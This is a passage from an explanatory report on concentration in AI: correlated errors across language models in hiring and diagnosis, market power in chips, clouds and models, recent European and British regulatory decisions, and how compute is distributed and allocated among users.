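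An employer who wants an independent judgement could buy a model from another company. Kim, Garg and colleagues tested how independent such a judgement would be in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). They compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on HELM, a Stanford leaderboard, and 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong.

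When two models both answered a question wrong on HELM, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, the figures were 42 percent and 13 percent. Two models with no publicly known connection, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer more than 99 percent of the time when both were wrong.

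Models from the same developer agreed more often, by about 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on HELM. Sharing a base architecture added almost 8 points on Hugging Face. On HELM, accuracy also had an effect, much larger than that of a shared developer: the regression predicts 13.5 points more agreement when both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average. Two excellent models from rival companies may therefore give less protection than they seem to.

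In a third dataset, on hiring, 20 models rated 1,800 pairings of a CV and a job. Kim and colleagues simulated employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. With 20 employers, each using a randomly chosen model, about 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the employers had picked applicants at random, the figure would have been 0.3 percent. Some of the applicants whom every simulated employer rejected were presumably unsuitable.

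Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that such comparisons with chance are too simple. Suppose a question has three wrong answers, and 80 percent of the people who get it wrong choose one that reflects a common misconception, while 10 percent choose each of the others. Two people who answer independently and both get it wrong would then choose the same answer 66 percent of the time (0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1²), which is more often than the models on HELM do.

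Jo and colleagues re-analysed the two leaderboards, allowing for the difficulty of each question and answer option. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and some turned slightly negative. But they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so if every model has the same blind spot, this method will classify the questions in it as hard. OpenAI's models looked almost independent of one another when the data included no other companies' models, and their correlation appeared only when those were added. Jo and colleagues conclude that the HELM data are inconclusive, but that the Hugging Face data show some monoculture, with models clustering by origin.

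Two models may miss the same tumour because they were trained on similar data or because the slide is hard to read. Either way, the second model doesn't help the patient, though the remedy depends on the cause. A model trained on different data might detect the tumour, but if the slide is hard to read, the hospital needs other evidence, such as another biopsy.

Studies of newer models give little reason to expect their errors to be independent. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent. Copies of one model add even less. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) estimates that ten copies are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters.

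In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) tested hiring decisions by ten open-weight models, each from a different provider and released in 2025 or later. Each model saw a vacancy and two invented applicants, and chose one to call for interview. The researchers counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models usually preferred the other person. Random choices would exclude about 1 percent of applicants. The models excluded 5.6 percent before post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, and 17.3 percent after it.

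Much of this increase probably benefits employers, since the post-trained models' choices depended more on how well applicants' skills and experience fitted the job. But post-training also made eight of the ten models less favourable to older applicants. Their exclusion rate was 20.1 percent, compared with 14.5 percent for younger applicants.

### When sharing a model is still worthwhile

The arithmetic for ten employers assumes that each has a fixed pass mark. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that employers usually have a fixed number of jobs. If ten firms with one vacancy each use the same ranking, the first hires the top candidate, the next hires the runner-up, and so on. Ten people get jobs, the same number as if every firm had its own ranking, so a shared model changes who is left out but not how many. (Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 paper.)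 The reply is persuasive for jobs and university places but not for medicine, because when a model misses one patient's tumour, no other patient gets a correct diagnosis as a result.

A shared model can also compensate for shared errors by making fewer of them. If the ten employers replace their independent models with a single one that wrongly rejects 5 percent of qualified people, wrongful rejections fall from 1,000 to 500, but the same 50 people are rejected by all ten employers. For someone who needs only one job, ten rejections are far worse than nine, so the less accurate independent models may be better. Most patients, by contrast, have their slides read at one hospital, so they gain from the lower error rate and lose little if other hospitals would have made the same mistake.

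In the job market that Kim and colleagues simulated, firms made the best hires when they used the latest models from several companies. Those models' errors were more correlated than those of randomly chosen models, but their greater accuracy outweighed this. Firms did worst when they all used the same randomly chosen model.

Hedden and Raghavan add that discrimination may be easier to find and remove in one model than in the combined effect of many. The pymetrics data partly support them. The vendor's own researchers had pooled all its jobs and found no racial gap large enough to prompt scrutiny under American guidelines. Bommasani and colleagues examined each job separately and found such a gap for Black applicants in 10.6 percent of jobs. They could do this because one vendor held all the records, but it took independent researchers with access to the data to find the gaps. A single vendor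 can correct a fault for every employer at once, but a bad update can also reach them all. Where employers use several models, checking each one individually is not enough, and Bone and colleagues want regulators to measure how correlated different firms' biases are.

A single model could combine the advantages of many. In Hedden and Raghavan's simulations, firms made better hires when they shared a ranking that averaged all their separate estimates than when each firm used its own. Using their own estimates still produced better hires than sharing an ordinary ranking. However, someone has to keep paying for the separate estimates, and Hedden and Raghavan doubt that pooling them is always practical.

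Hedden and Raghavan consider lost exploration perhaps the most compelling objection to monoculture. A recruitment platform that always shows the candidates who look best may never discover that it has underrated someone. If several platforms learn separately, an unlucky start on one doesn't affect the others. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, in a simple choice between two options, separate groups are eventually more likely to identify the better one. Large platforms reduce the problem by deliberately trying options they are unsure about.

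Using different models doesn't always reduce accuracy. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises research showing that, for many tasks, a range of models can be equally accurate but disagree about individuals. A hospital that wants a second model should therefore test it on old slides with known diagnoses and count the tumours that both models miss. Suppose the current model misses 10 tumours in 100. Model B misses 8, including 7 of those 10, while model C misses 15 but only 4 of those 10. Model B is the better replacement during an outage because it misses fewer tumours overall, but model C is the better check on the current model because it would catch 6 of the 10 missed tumours, compared with 3 for model B. The hospital would also have to compare the two models' false alarms.

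## Does control of AI by a few firms amount to monopoly power?

A hospital can switch to a second diagnostic model only if some company will sell it one on acceptable terms. If one company supplied every suitable model, it could raise the price, neglect the product or turn a hospital away, even if its servers never failed. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) groups market concentration with single points of failure, but either can occur without the other, since rival companies can share a hidden fault and a monopolist can have excellent backups.

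In economics, a firm has market power when it can profitably keep its prices above the level that competition would allow. A monopolist has no close competitor, while in an oligopoly a few firms supply most of the market. But even a firm with a large market share may have little market power if its customers can leave easily and new rivals can enter, so market share alone isn't enough to show market power. Shares also differ a lot between the layers of an AI service.

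### Who owns compute and who uses it

The best data are on compute. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, estimates that five hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Epoch had not finalised its figures for 2026. It measures compute in H100 equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 processor, and its estimates rely heavily on company disclosures and analysts' reports.

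The five companies own unequal shares of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts Google at around a quarter and Meta at roughly a tenth, which leaves about 36 percent for Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle together. Google is the largest owner, so no two companies have more than half, and the Nakamoto coefficient must be 3 or 4. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is probably between 1,150 and 1,600, depending mostly on how the 36 percent is split among the other three. Under the 2023 American merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated above 1,800. Compute has a few big owners whose joint share is growing, but by these measures none is close to a monopoly.

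Owning compute is different from using it. When a developer rents compute, Epoch AI credits it to the cloud company that owns the chips. This matters a great deal for OpenAI and Anthropic, which own very little of the hardware they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives separate estimates of how much compute five leading developers were using in December 2025:

| Developer | Compute used (millions of H100 equivalents) | 90 percent range | Where it comes from |
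|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Rented, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Parent company |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Rented, mainly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Parent company, plus some rented |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Mostly its own |

Together they used about 6.1 million of the 16 million that Epoch thinks were in operation, or 38 percent. (If new chips take six months to come into use instead of three, their share is about half.) Much of the rest runs recommendation systems, smaller developers' models and other kinds of AI.

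The developers' share of compute may grow quickly. Epoch AI illustrates this with a simple case in which the two largest users together start with 20 percent of the world's compute and quadruple their capacity each year while the world total triples. Their share would reach about 40 percent after two and a half years and 80 percent after five. Epoch does not expect this to happen automatically, since it would require an enormous expansion of chip production or leave less compute for everyone else. If it did happen, compute would have a few dominant customers as well as a few dominant owners, and each side would have some bargaining power over the other.

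Large AI developers have some leverage over the firms that supply their computing power. Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent all of SpaceX's first Memphis data centre and part of the second, for up to $15 billion a year. SpaceX would be reluctant to lose such a large customer, even though the two compete in selling chatbots. OpenAI has added Amazon and Google to its suppliers. A small developer has no such leverage, and the current shortage makes its position worse. The hourly price of renting an AI processor rose by about 30 percent in 2026, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, is growing about tenfold a year while supply grows three- or fourfold. Prices also rise in competitive markets when goods are scarce, so the increase doesn't prove that the owners have market power. But the shortage means that a customer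 who falls out with one cloud provider may find that the others have no spare capacity.

### Chips, clouds and models

Nvidia is the leading designer of AI chips, but some of its largest customers now design their own, including Google (TPUs) and Amazon (Trainium). These chips are serious alternatives to Nvidia's. At the end of 2025, Amazon's campus in Indiana supplied Anthropic with Trainium chips equivalent to about 500,000 H100s, around two-fifths of Epoch's central estimate for all the compute Anthropic used. But Google and Amazon also own clouds, so a developer who wants to avoid Nvidia on this scale will often end up depending on a hyperscaler.

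AWS has about 28 percent of global cloud sales, Microsoft's Azure 21 percent and Google Cloud 14 percent, according to Kirkwood (2026), in *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight to*. The two leaders together have just under half the market, so the Nakamoto coefficient is 3. The three companies contribute 1,421 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, and the many smaller ones add little. These figures include ordinary storage and web hosting, but Epoch AI thinks the same three companies are almost certainly the largest AI clouds too. Europe depends heavily on the big American providers, which had 65 percent of its market in 2024, while European providers had 15 percent.

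Nobody publishes a full count of which models people use. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes an "OpenAI-Anthropic duopoly" that has begun to face real competition. As evidence, it cites Fireworks, a company that runs open-weight models for customers. Fireworks was handling more than 40 trillion tokens a day by August 2026, twice as many as OpenAI's API had handled at the end of March.

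The comparison overstates Fireworks' position against OpenAI. If OpenAI's traffic grew at the tenfold annual rate that Epoch estimates for overall demand, it would have risen about two and a half times between March and August, putting OpenAI ahead again. OpenAI's figure also leaves out ChatGPT. And a company that serves cheaper models can lead in tokens while being far behind in revenue. Still, Fireworks' volume is large enough to show that customers use open-weight models for real work.

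### How size can become market power

Research and training cost about the same however many people use the result, so the developer with the most users can spend the least per user on them. Press reports cited by Epoch AI put OpenAI's spending on cloud compute at $16 billion in 2025. About half of its compute went to research and training and half to serving roughly a billion users, or about $8 per user for each.

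Suppose that a rival does the same research but has only 50 million users. Serving each one still costs $8, but the research now costs $160 a user:

$8 billion / 50 million + $8 = $168

OpenAI could charge an average of $16 and cover its compute bill, while at that price the rival would lose $152 on every user. The advantage is much smaller if the rival can learn from others' work. If it reaches nearly the same quality for a tenth of the research budget, its cost falls to $24 a user, and a modest difference in quality or service might keep it in business. The protection scale gives the leaders therefore depends on how expensive it is to follow them.

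The same arithmetic makes market power hard to recognise. The textbook measure, the Lerner index, is the gap between price and the cost of serving one more customer, divided by the price. At a price of $16 it is (16 − 8) / 16 = 0.5, which would look like substantial market power in a business such as farming. Yet at that price OpenAI would only break even on compute. In industries with high fixed costs, a firm may need a large markup to survive, so regulators also have to look at profits and at whether other firms could enter the market.

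A model can also improve with use. If a rare tumour appears in one slide in 10,000 and each hospital reads 50,000 slides a year, a vendor with forty hospitals sees about 200 examples a year, and a vendor with two hospitals sees ten. If the hospitals let both vendors train on these slides, the larger vendor should improve its model faster on that tumour and win more hospitals. The advantage shrinks as examples accumulate, because the two-thousandth example improves a model less than the twentieth.

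Switching costs protect a firm even when its rivals' products are just as good. Suppose moving to another vendor would cost a hospital $300,000 in testing, retraining and new connections to its records, and that contracts last three years. The current vendor can charge up to $100,000 a year more than its rival before leaving becomes worthwhile. Hospitals choosing their first vendor can still get a good price, since vendors will compete hard for customers who are likely to stay.

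The last route to market power is to own several layers. Google designs chips, runs a cloud, develops models and puts them into its search engine and office software. Such a company can often work more cheaply than separate firms, because it doesn't pay a supplier's markup at each stage. It can also favour its own products, for example by raising the price of the compute it sells to rival developers or by giving its own developers scarce chips first.

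In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) describe fierce competition among the leading developers but expect economies of scale and scope to push the market towards greater concentration. Their two main worries are that the market could tip, meaning that one firm's lead becomes self-reinforcing until the others can't catch up, and that firms with a strong position in one layer could extend it to the next.

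A US Federal Trade Commission staff report of January 2025 examined ties between layers in Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and in Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The cloud companies had invested billions and received equity, shares of revenue and some rights to be consulted. The developers had promised to spend much of the money on their investors' clouds. Staff saw three risks to watch. Such deals could make it harder for developers to switch providers, leave less compute and talent for other companies, and give the cloud companies sensitive information about the developers' technology and business. OpenAI and Anthropic have both added suppliers since then, which eases the worry about switching, but the new suppliers include the same few hyperscalers.

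### What European and British regulators have decided

On 8 December 2026 the European Commission named AWS and Azure as the first cloud "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act, a law that places special duties on the largest digital platforms. The Commission normally identifies gatekeepers by size, including a test of 45 million monthly users in the EU. Kirkwood explains that cloud services had avoided being named because they mostly sell through contracts with businesses, which makes individual users hard to count. The Commission instead opened investigations in November 2025 and decided on other grounds.

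It found that the two services had led the market for nearly two decades and that many businesses depended on them. Proprietary technical features made switching difficult for customers, and the companies' heavy investment in AI was reinforcing their position. The Brussels Times' *Amazon and Microsoft face new EU rules over cloud dependency concerns* (2026) quotes the Commission as describing the services as "important gateways" for industries including healthcare and finance.

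Amazon and Microsoft have six months to comply and face fines of up to 10 percent of worldwide turnover if they don't. They will have to let customers move their data continuously and in real time, and switch between the software products offered in each cloud. But few of the law's other articles suit cloud computing, and the Commission is still investigating whether the law is the right instrument for regulating it. The Commission concluded that customers depend on both companies and find it hard to leave, but it did not find that either company is a monopolist or has abused its position.

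Britain has moved more slowly. After an earlier inquiry into the cloud market, its Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) concluded that competition was not working well and planned further scrutiny of AWS and Microsoft (DCD, *"Competition is not working well," says UK CMA concluding cloud market investigation*). In October 2026 the CMA proposed to give Microsoft "strategic market status" for its business software, which would allow the regulator to impose rules on the company's conduct.

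*Microsoft faces tougher UK oversight under CMA proposal* (Ingham, 2026) reports that the CMA cited barriers to switching and is looking at how Microsoft bundles its products and at the position of rivals to Copilot, its AI assistant. A company that already pays for Microsoft's office software may accept Copilot as part of the package without comparing it with alternatives. *CMA Publishes Microsoft Software Review Responses Ahead of 2027 Decision* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the CMA may next examine cloud licensing and AI features. The deadline for a final ruling is 13 February 2027 (CMA, *Proposed decision*, 2026).

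### How much competition there is

The best evidence against monopoly is at the model layer, where open-weight models have stayed close behind the leaders. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed models since January 2026, based on an index that combines many tests of ability. The average gap was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

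Raschka (2026) made a similar estimate with a different index on 3 December in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. The best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. A hospital that can't use Chinese models, perhaps because of government rules, therefore has to accept a lag of about six months instead of three.

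The lag also depends on the task. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a longer lag for cybersecurity, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* mentions a lag of about seven months in reading photographs of half-assembled furniture. Raschka points out that developers may have had stronger models privately before release, so all these figures measure the gap between released models.

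Even an inferior open-weight model limits what a closed developer can charge. If a hospital can run an open-weight model for $3 a slide and thinks a closed model's greater accuracy is worth another $4, the closed model's developer can charge at most $7. If the next open-weight release halves the difference in accuracy, the limit falls to $5.

List prices fit this pattern. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (September 2026) found an open model that scored two points below Claude Fable 5 on a widely used index at 30 percent of the price. A customer satisfied with that score could have cut its bill by about 70 percent if the open model needed no more tokens for the same job. Mozilla campaigns for open software, but the scores came from an independent testing firm and the prices from the vendors.

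Closed developers also take business from one another. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026, in a market that OpenAI had opened with ChatGPT. Such growth would be very unusual if customers were locked in. Amazon's release of a strong open-weight model also suggests that companies can still enter the market, although it does little to ease worries about hyperscalers. Amazon can afford to give the model away because many of its users will rent Amazon's compute to run it.

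If the market were tipping as Korinek and Vipra fear, followers should be falling further behind. Epoch found that the open-weight lag widened slightly between October 2025 and spring 2026. Raschka's December estimate of the lag is under four months, but it comes from a different index, so it can't show that the trend has reversed. Neither result suggests that the leader is pulling away permanently.

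Open-weight competition could still weaken for largely non-technical reasons. It relies on companies continuing to publish expensive models. None of the sixteen notable releases that Mozilla examined included the full recipe for the training data, so outsiders could not easily continue the work. Mozilla also notes that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 before deciding against it.

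### Which layers are monopolies

The clearest monopoly belongs to ASML, a Dutch company several steps up the supply chain from anything a hospital buys. It is the only commercial supplier of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC uses these machines to make chips for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, and is close to a monopolist itself for the best AI chips. Chip design is less concentrated because Google and Amazon offer alternatives to Nvidia's chips, although a hospital or small developer can't buy these and install them in its own building on the same terms as Nvidia's.

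The markets for compute and cloud services are oligopolies. Several large companies compete for big customers, so none of them is a monopolist, but high switching costs and scarce capacity give them considerable power over their existing customers.

The market for frontier models is also an oligopoly, with about five well-funded developers and a leader that changes over time. The market for models a few months behind the frontier is contested and has many sellers. Most hospitals probably need only these models for routine work, but a company that competes on having the best possible AI for writing software may have just two or three realistic suppliers. The market for applications is mostly contested, except where they depend on a product that people already use for something else, such as an office suite or a messaging service.

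### Cutting off one customer

A company can have great power over a customer without being a monopolist. Suppose that ten vendors sell good diagnostic models at low prices, and one of them closes a hospital's account. The hospital can find another vendor, but if testing and installation take six weeks, that period will be very difficult. Alternatives limit a vendor's market power, but its power over any one participant depends on how quickly that participant can switch to them. Three recent cases differ mainly in how quickly the affected participants could switch.

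In August 2025, WIRED reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to its Claude models. Anthropic said OpenAI's technical staff had broken its terms of service, which forbid customers to use Claude to build competing products. OpenAI replied that testing rivals' models is standard industry practice and helps to improve safety, and that Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API. Anthropic said it would continue to allow access for benchmarking and safety tests. The loss was mostly an inconvenience for OpenAI, which had its own models, but a similar cutoff could have put a start-up out of business if its only product was built on Claude.

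The following month Microsoft disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. The Guardian had reported that Israeli military intelligence was using Azure to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on a vast scale. Microsoft said that its terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians and that its review had found evidence supporting parts of the report. The Israeli military had said earlier that Microsoft was not working with it on storing or processing data. Many people will approve, but a private company decided which services a government body could use, based on its own reading of its own contract.

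The third case concerns access to users. Meta changed WhatsApp's terms for businesses so that rival AI companies could no longer offer their assistants there, leaving only Meta's own. It later offered to let them back in for a fee. In June 2026 the European Commission ordered Meta to restore access while an antitrust investigation continues (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, said that the fee was too high for competitors to sustain and that in such a fast market they might be gone before a normal investigation ended. Meta said it would appeal, objecting that some of the world's largest companies would get a service for free that many European businesses pay for.

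The Commission's full decision, published in October, rejected Meta's arguments that rivals did not need WhatsApp and that technical strain justified excluding them, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. The order can last up to three years. An AI company can rent from another cloud or license another model, but it has no equivalent alternative to WhatsApp, so in this case Meta's power over particular participants came from something close to a monopoly in a neighbouring market.

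### How experts rank the danger

Some researchers worry about concentration for larger reasons than prices or closed accounts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, see one another's reasons and can revise their answers. In late 2025, 272 experts considered 24 risks that AI might pose over the next five years.

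Concentration of power ranked fourth for severity, with an average of 3.47 on a scale from 1 to 5. The first three risks all scored 3.49 and the fifth scored 3.44, so the order near the top means very little. The experts put the chance of a catastrophe from concentrated power at 18 percent if governments and companies took no new measures, and at 11 percent if they took pragmatic ones. Every participant also chose the three risks that concerned them most, and 23.5 percent included concentration of power, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8 percent.

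These numbers are expert opinions. Saeri and colleagues say they are not calibrated frequencies, and nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes to check them against. Participants rated severity only for risks in their own area of expertise, and people who choose to study a danger may take it more seriously than others do. In their comments, participants also gave reasons that others can examine. Several pointed to economies of scale in compute and to AI developers' ability to capture the benefits of their own technology, both of which are mechanisms that competition economists study.

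The study's question was also much broader than monopoly. Its definition combines concentrated power with unfairly distributed benefits and growing inequality. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, the lasting loss of democracy, or more than $100 billion in financial damage. That financial threshold is below the hyperscalers' capital spending in the first quarter of 2026 alone, which Epoch AI puts at $156 billion. An expert who expected customers to overpay for AI for a few years could therefore have given the same answer as one who expected a dictatorship.

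## Who gets computing power, and how should it be divided?

A hospital can be short of compute even when no company has a monopoly, because it has too little money, there are too few chips, or whoever allocates the chips favours another customer. Only favouritism is a fault of central management as such, though critics of centralised AI often treat all three as one complaint. Poor hospitals would still be poor in a market with many sellers, and a shortage of chips would persist even if every hospital owned an equal share of them.

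### Which countries have compute

Governments mean different things when they say they want their own compute. In *AI Compute Sovereignty*, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu distinguish between having the machines on national territory, having a domestic company own them, and having a domestic company supply the chips. Their census covers nine American, Chinese and European public cloud providers, which together have about 70 percent of the world market.

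These providers had 225 cloud regions (clusters of large, connected data centres), according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. Only 132 of the regions had AI chips, and these were in 33 countries. Nine of those countries had only chips suited to running models, not training them. The EU had 27 of the regions with AI chips, the United States 26 and China 22. Brazil was the only country in South America with any, and South Africa the only one in Africa.

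The EU looks level with the United States in number of cloud regions, but these regions vary enormously in size. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates, mainly from customs records, that 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, leaving 18 percent for everybody else. Smuggling makes the Chinese figure uncertain. Epoch's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's compute at the end of 2025.

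Ownership is even more concentrated. In the census, which leaves out small local providers, only the United States, China and a few European countries have AI regions run by a domestic company. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, a review of 775 data centre projects outside the United States, finds that American companies operate 48 percent of them by value. If that share also held for compute, and American companies ran all the compute in the United States, they would operate about 85 percent of the world's AI compute (72 + 0.48 × 28). This estimate is rough because investment is only a proxy for compute, but it shows that a country may gain little control by hosting a data centre.

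A hospital can use AI without having AI chips nearby. One in Kenya, for example, can send its slides to a server in South Africa or Ireland, and a delay of a fraction of a second won't matter. This stops working if the law forbids sending patients' data abroad, or if a foreign government tells the cloud provider to stop serving the hospital.

Some governments are therefore prepared to pay for local control. According to Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying*, the EU's Cloud and AI Development Act sets four tiers of requirements for European ownership and location to keep foreign providers away from sensitive work. Delphi Digital's *Cloud Walls* puts the extra cost of moving work from a global cloud to a local one at 20 to 30 percent. It adds that small national clouds often have chips a generation old, because Nvidia has tended to serve its largest customers first. Delphi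 is a crypto research firm arguing for blockchain-based alternatives, so its figures need some caution.

### Unequal money

Companies have more computing power than universities mostly because they have more money. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. A university group with a $1 million grant, 1/50,000 of OpenAI's 2026 compute budget, could rent about ten of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for a year at $11 an hour each.

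Small customers have also paid more per chip. Until November 2026, SpaceX charged them about $15 to $15.50 an hour for a Blackwell chip. It then cut the price to between $10 and $12, roughly what large customers such as Anthropic and Google were already paying, according to SemiAnalysis research described in TMTPost's *SpaceX reportedly cuts Blackwell rents by up to 35 percent*. Small customers had therefore been paying between 25 and 55 percent more than large ones. Some of this premium might have reflected the cost of dealing with many small accounts, but that cost presumably didn't vanish in November, so most of the premium was probably due to small customers having no other supplier.

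### Physical scarcity

There is good evidence that demand for running models is outgrowing supply, but it depends on what people ask the models to do. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how many tokens Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, which provide about 40 percent of the world's AI compute, could produce if they all ran the open-weight model Kimi K2.6. They could produce 20 billion tokens a second with requests of 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million with requests of 128,000 tokens, which are more typical of long coding-agent sessions.

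In the article's next scenario, every software engineer who uses AI daily uses it as heavily as engineers at Meta or Apple. Together they would want between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. The same chips could easily meet this demand if requests were short, but might have far too little capacity if requests were long. A hospital that sends brief questions to a small model may hardly notice a shortage that forces a software company to ration its engineers' use of AI.

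The outlook is worse because demand is growing faster than supply, though how much faster is unclear. If demand grows tenfold a year and supply 3.4-fold, as the article estimates, the ratio of demand to supply roughly triples each year. Epoch AI's *AI chips* gives a newer estimate that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, which would mean the ratio only roughly doubles. The demand figures are also weak, because they mix large models with small ones and cover a period when many prices fell. Still, Anthropic has cut customers' quotas at peak hours and offered incentives to use its models at other times, which a company with plenty of spare chips would have little reason to do.

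More chips would relieve this shortage, but factories take years to build. Until supply catches up, changing who allocates computing power can only change who goes without it. TSMC said in January 2026 that it would spend up to $56 billion that year on expansion, and customers were still asking for more, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that memory and advanced packaging, which joins chips and memory into one unit, are also under strain.

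Scarcity also gives richer buyers a bigger advantage. For most of 2026, the big AI developers and hyperscalers, which can borrow easily, reserved nearly all new chips through contracts of up to five years. Leases of under three years almost disappeared from the market, according to SemiAnalysis data in iFeng's *Rents for Nvidia's top GPUs fall for the first time* (2026). A small laboratory that could afford the hourly rate but couldn't commit to paying it for five years often had nothing to rent.

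This began to change in November, when rents for Nvidia's B300 and GB300 chips fell by 10 percent, the first monthly fall on record for most types of contract. SemiAnalysis attributes the fall to new supply. Nvidia's partners are preparing more than 600 megawatts of capacity, mostly for leases of one to three years, and SpaceX is building three gigawatts, some of it for short leases. New American export rules also freed about 300 megawatts that overseas customers had been renting.

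Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, replied that there are now two markets, with rents falling for clusters of fewer than 5,000 chips without very fast connections and still rising steeply for large, fast ones. Musk's company rents out large clusters, so it benefits if customers believe this. But the distinction makes technical sense, because training a frontier model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, while reading a hospital's slides does not. The shortage may be ending for hospitals and university groups but continuing for anyone hoping to train a rival to the best models.

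### An allocator that favours itself

Favouritism is the hardest of the three causes to prove. Proving it requires showing that two customers with the same money and the same kind of job, who asked at the same time, got different treatment because of who they are.

Google rents compute to its rivals. According to Epoch AI, Google says that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business and the rest goes to Google DeepMind and internal uses such as recommendation systems. This split alone doesn't show that Google prioritises its own models, because nobody knows how a neutral owner would divide the same chips.

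Long contracts give existing tenants some protection from an owner that wants the computing power for itself. In December, SpaceX was short of compute for its own model, Grok, while renting chips to rivals. Musk was looking for outside chips to run Grok so that SpaceX could use the unrented part of its Colossus 2 data centre for training. The contracts that shut small laboratories out of the market for most of the year also helped tenants such as Anthropic rely on their supply.

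Governments openly favour their own country's users when they allocate computing power. Under recent American policy, companies seeking a licence to export H200 chips to China must show that the sale won't reduce the capacity available to American customers, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*. The United States has also restricted Chinese companies' remote use of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expects this to leave more chips for American developers in the short term. Both policies may have good security reasons, but they are the clearest case of a central authority deciding who gets compute, because a Chinese company can't get round them by paying more.

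### Four ways to divide the same machines

Hospitals that share a cluster must decide how to divide it. *Dominant Resource Fairness* (Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, 2011) proposes a rule for cases where users need different mixtures of resources. Its standard example is a cluster with 9 processors and 18 GB of memory. Each of user A's tasks needs 1 processor and 4 GB, and each of user B's needs 3 processors and 1 GB. Both users have more work than the cluster can handle.

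The table shows what four methods would do, treating tasks as divisible, so that a quarter of a task is possible:

| Method | A's tasks | B's tasks | Processors used | Memory used (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queue, with A first | 4.5 | 0 | 4.5 | 18 |
| Fixed quotas of half each | 2.25 | 1.5 | 6.75 | 10.5 |
| Prices, with equal budgets | 4.09 | 1.64 | 9 | 18 |
| Dominant Resource Fairness | 3 | 2 | 9 | 14 |

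A queue is simple, but if A arrives first, it fills the memory and B has to wait, even though half the processors are idle. If B arrives first, it takes all nine processors and A has to wait. The manager can let urgent work go first, but that gives everyone a reason to call their work urgent.

Quotas protect B from A, but they waste a lot of capacity because A runs out of memory while it still has spare processors, and B has the opposite problem. People also find ways round quotas. Ghodsi and colleagues mention in their slides a search company that gave dedicated machines to users who could keep them about 80 percent busy, and some users qualified by running programs that did nothing except loop.

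Pricing puts all of a cluster's resources to use. If A and B each start with half the cluster and can trade, B trades about 7.4 GB of memory it doesn't need for 0.4 of a processor, and both finish more work than under quotas. Prices also encourage people to build more capacity, which no method of dividing a fixed cluster can do.

Prices have two weaknesses. First, the result in the table assumes equal budgets, but in a real market a rich hospital with routine work can outbid a poor clinic with an emergency. Second, when a computer works out the trades from what users say they need, users can gain by misstating their needs. If B pretends to need 2 GB per task, the calculation gives it 5.4 processors instead of 4.9, because B appears to have less memory to spare. B's output rises from 1.64 tasks to 1.8, and A's falls from 4.09 to 3.6.

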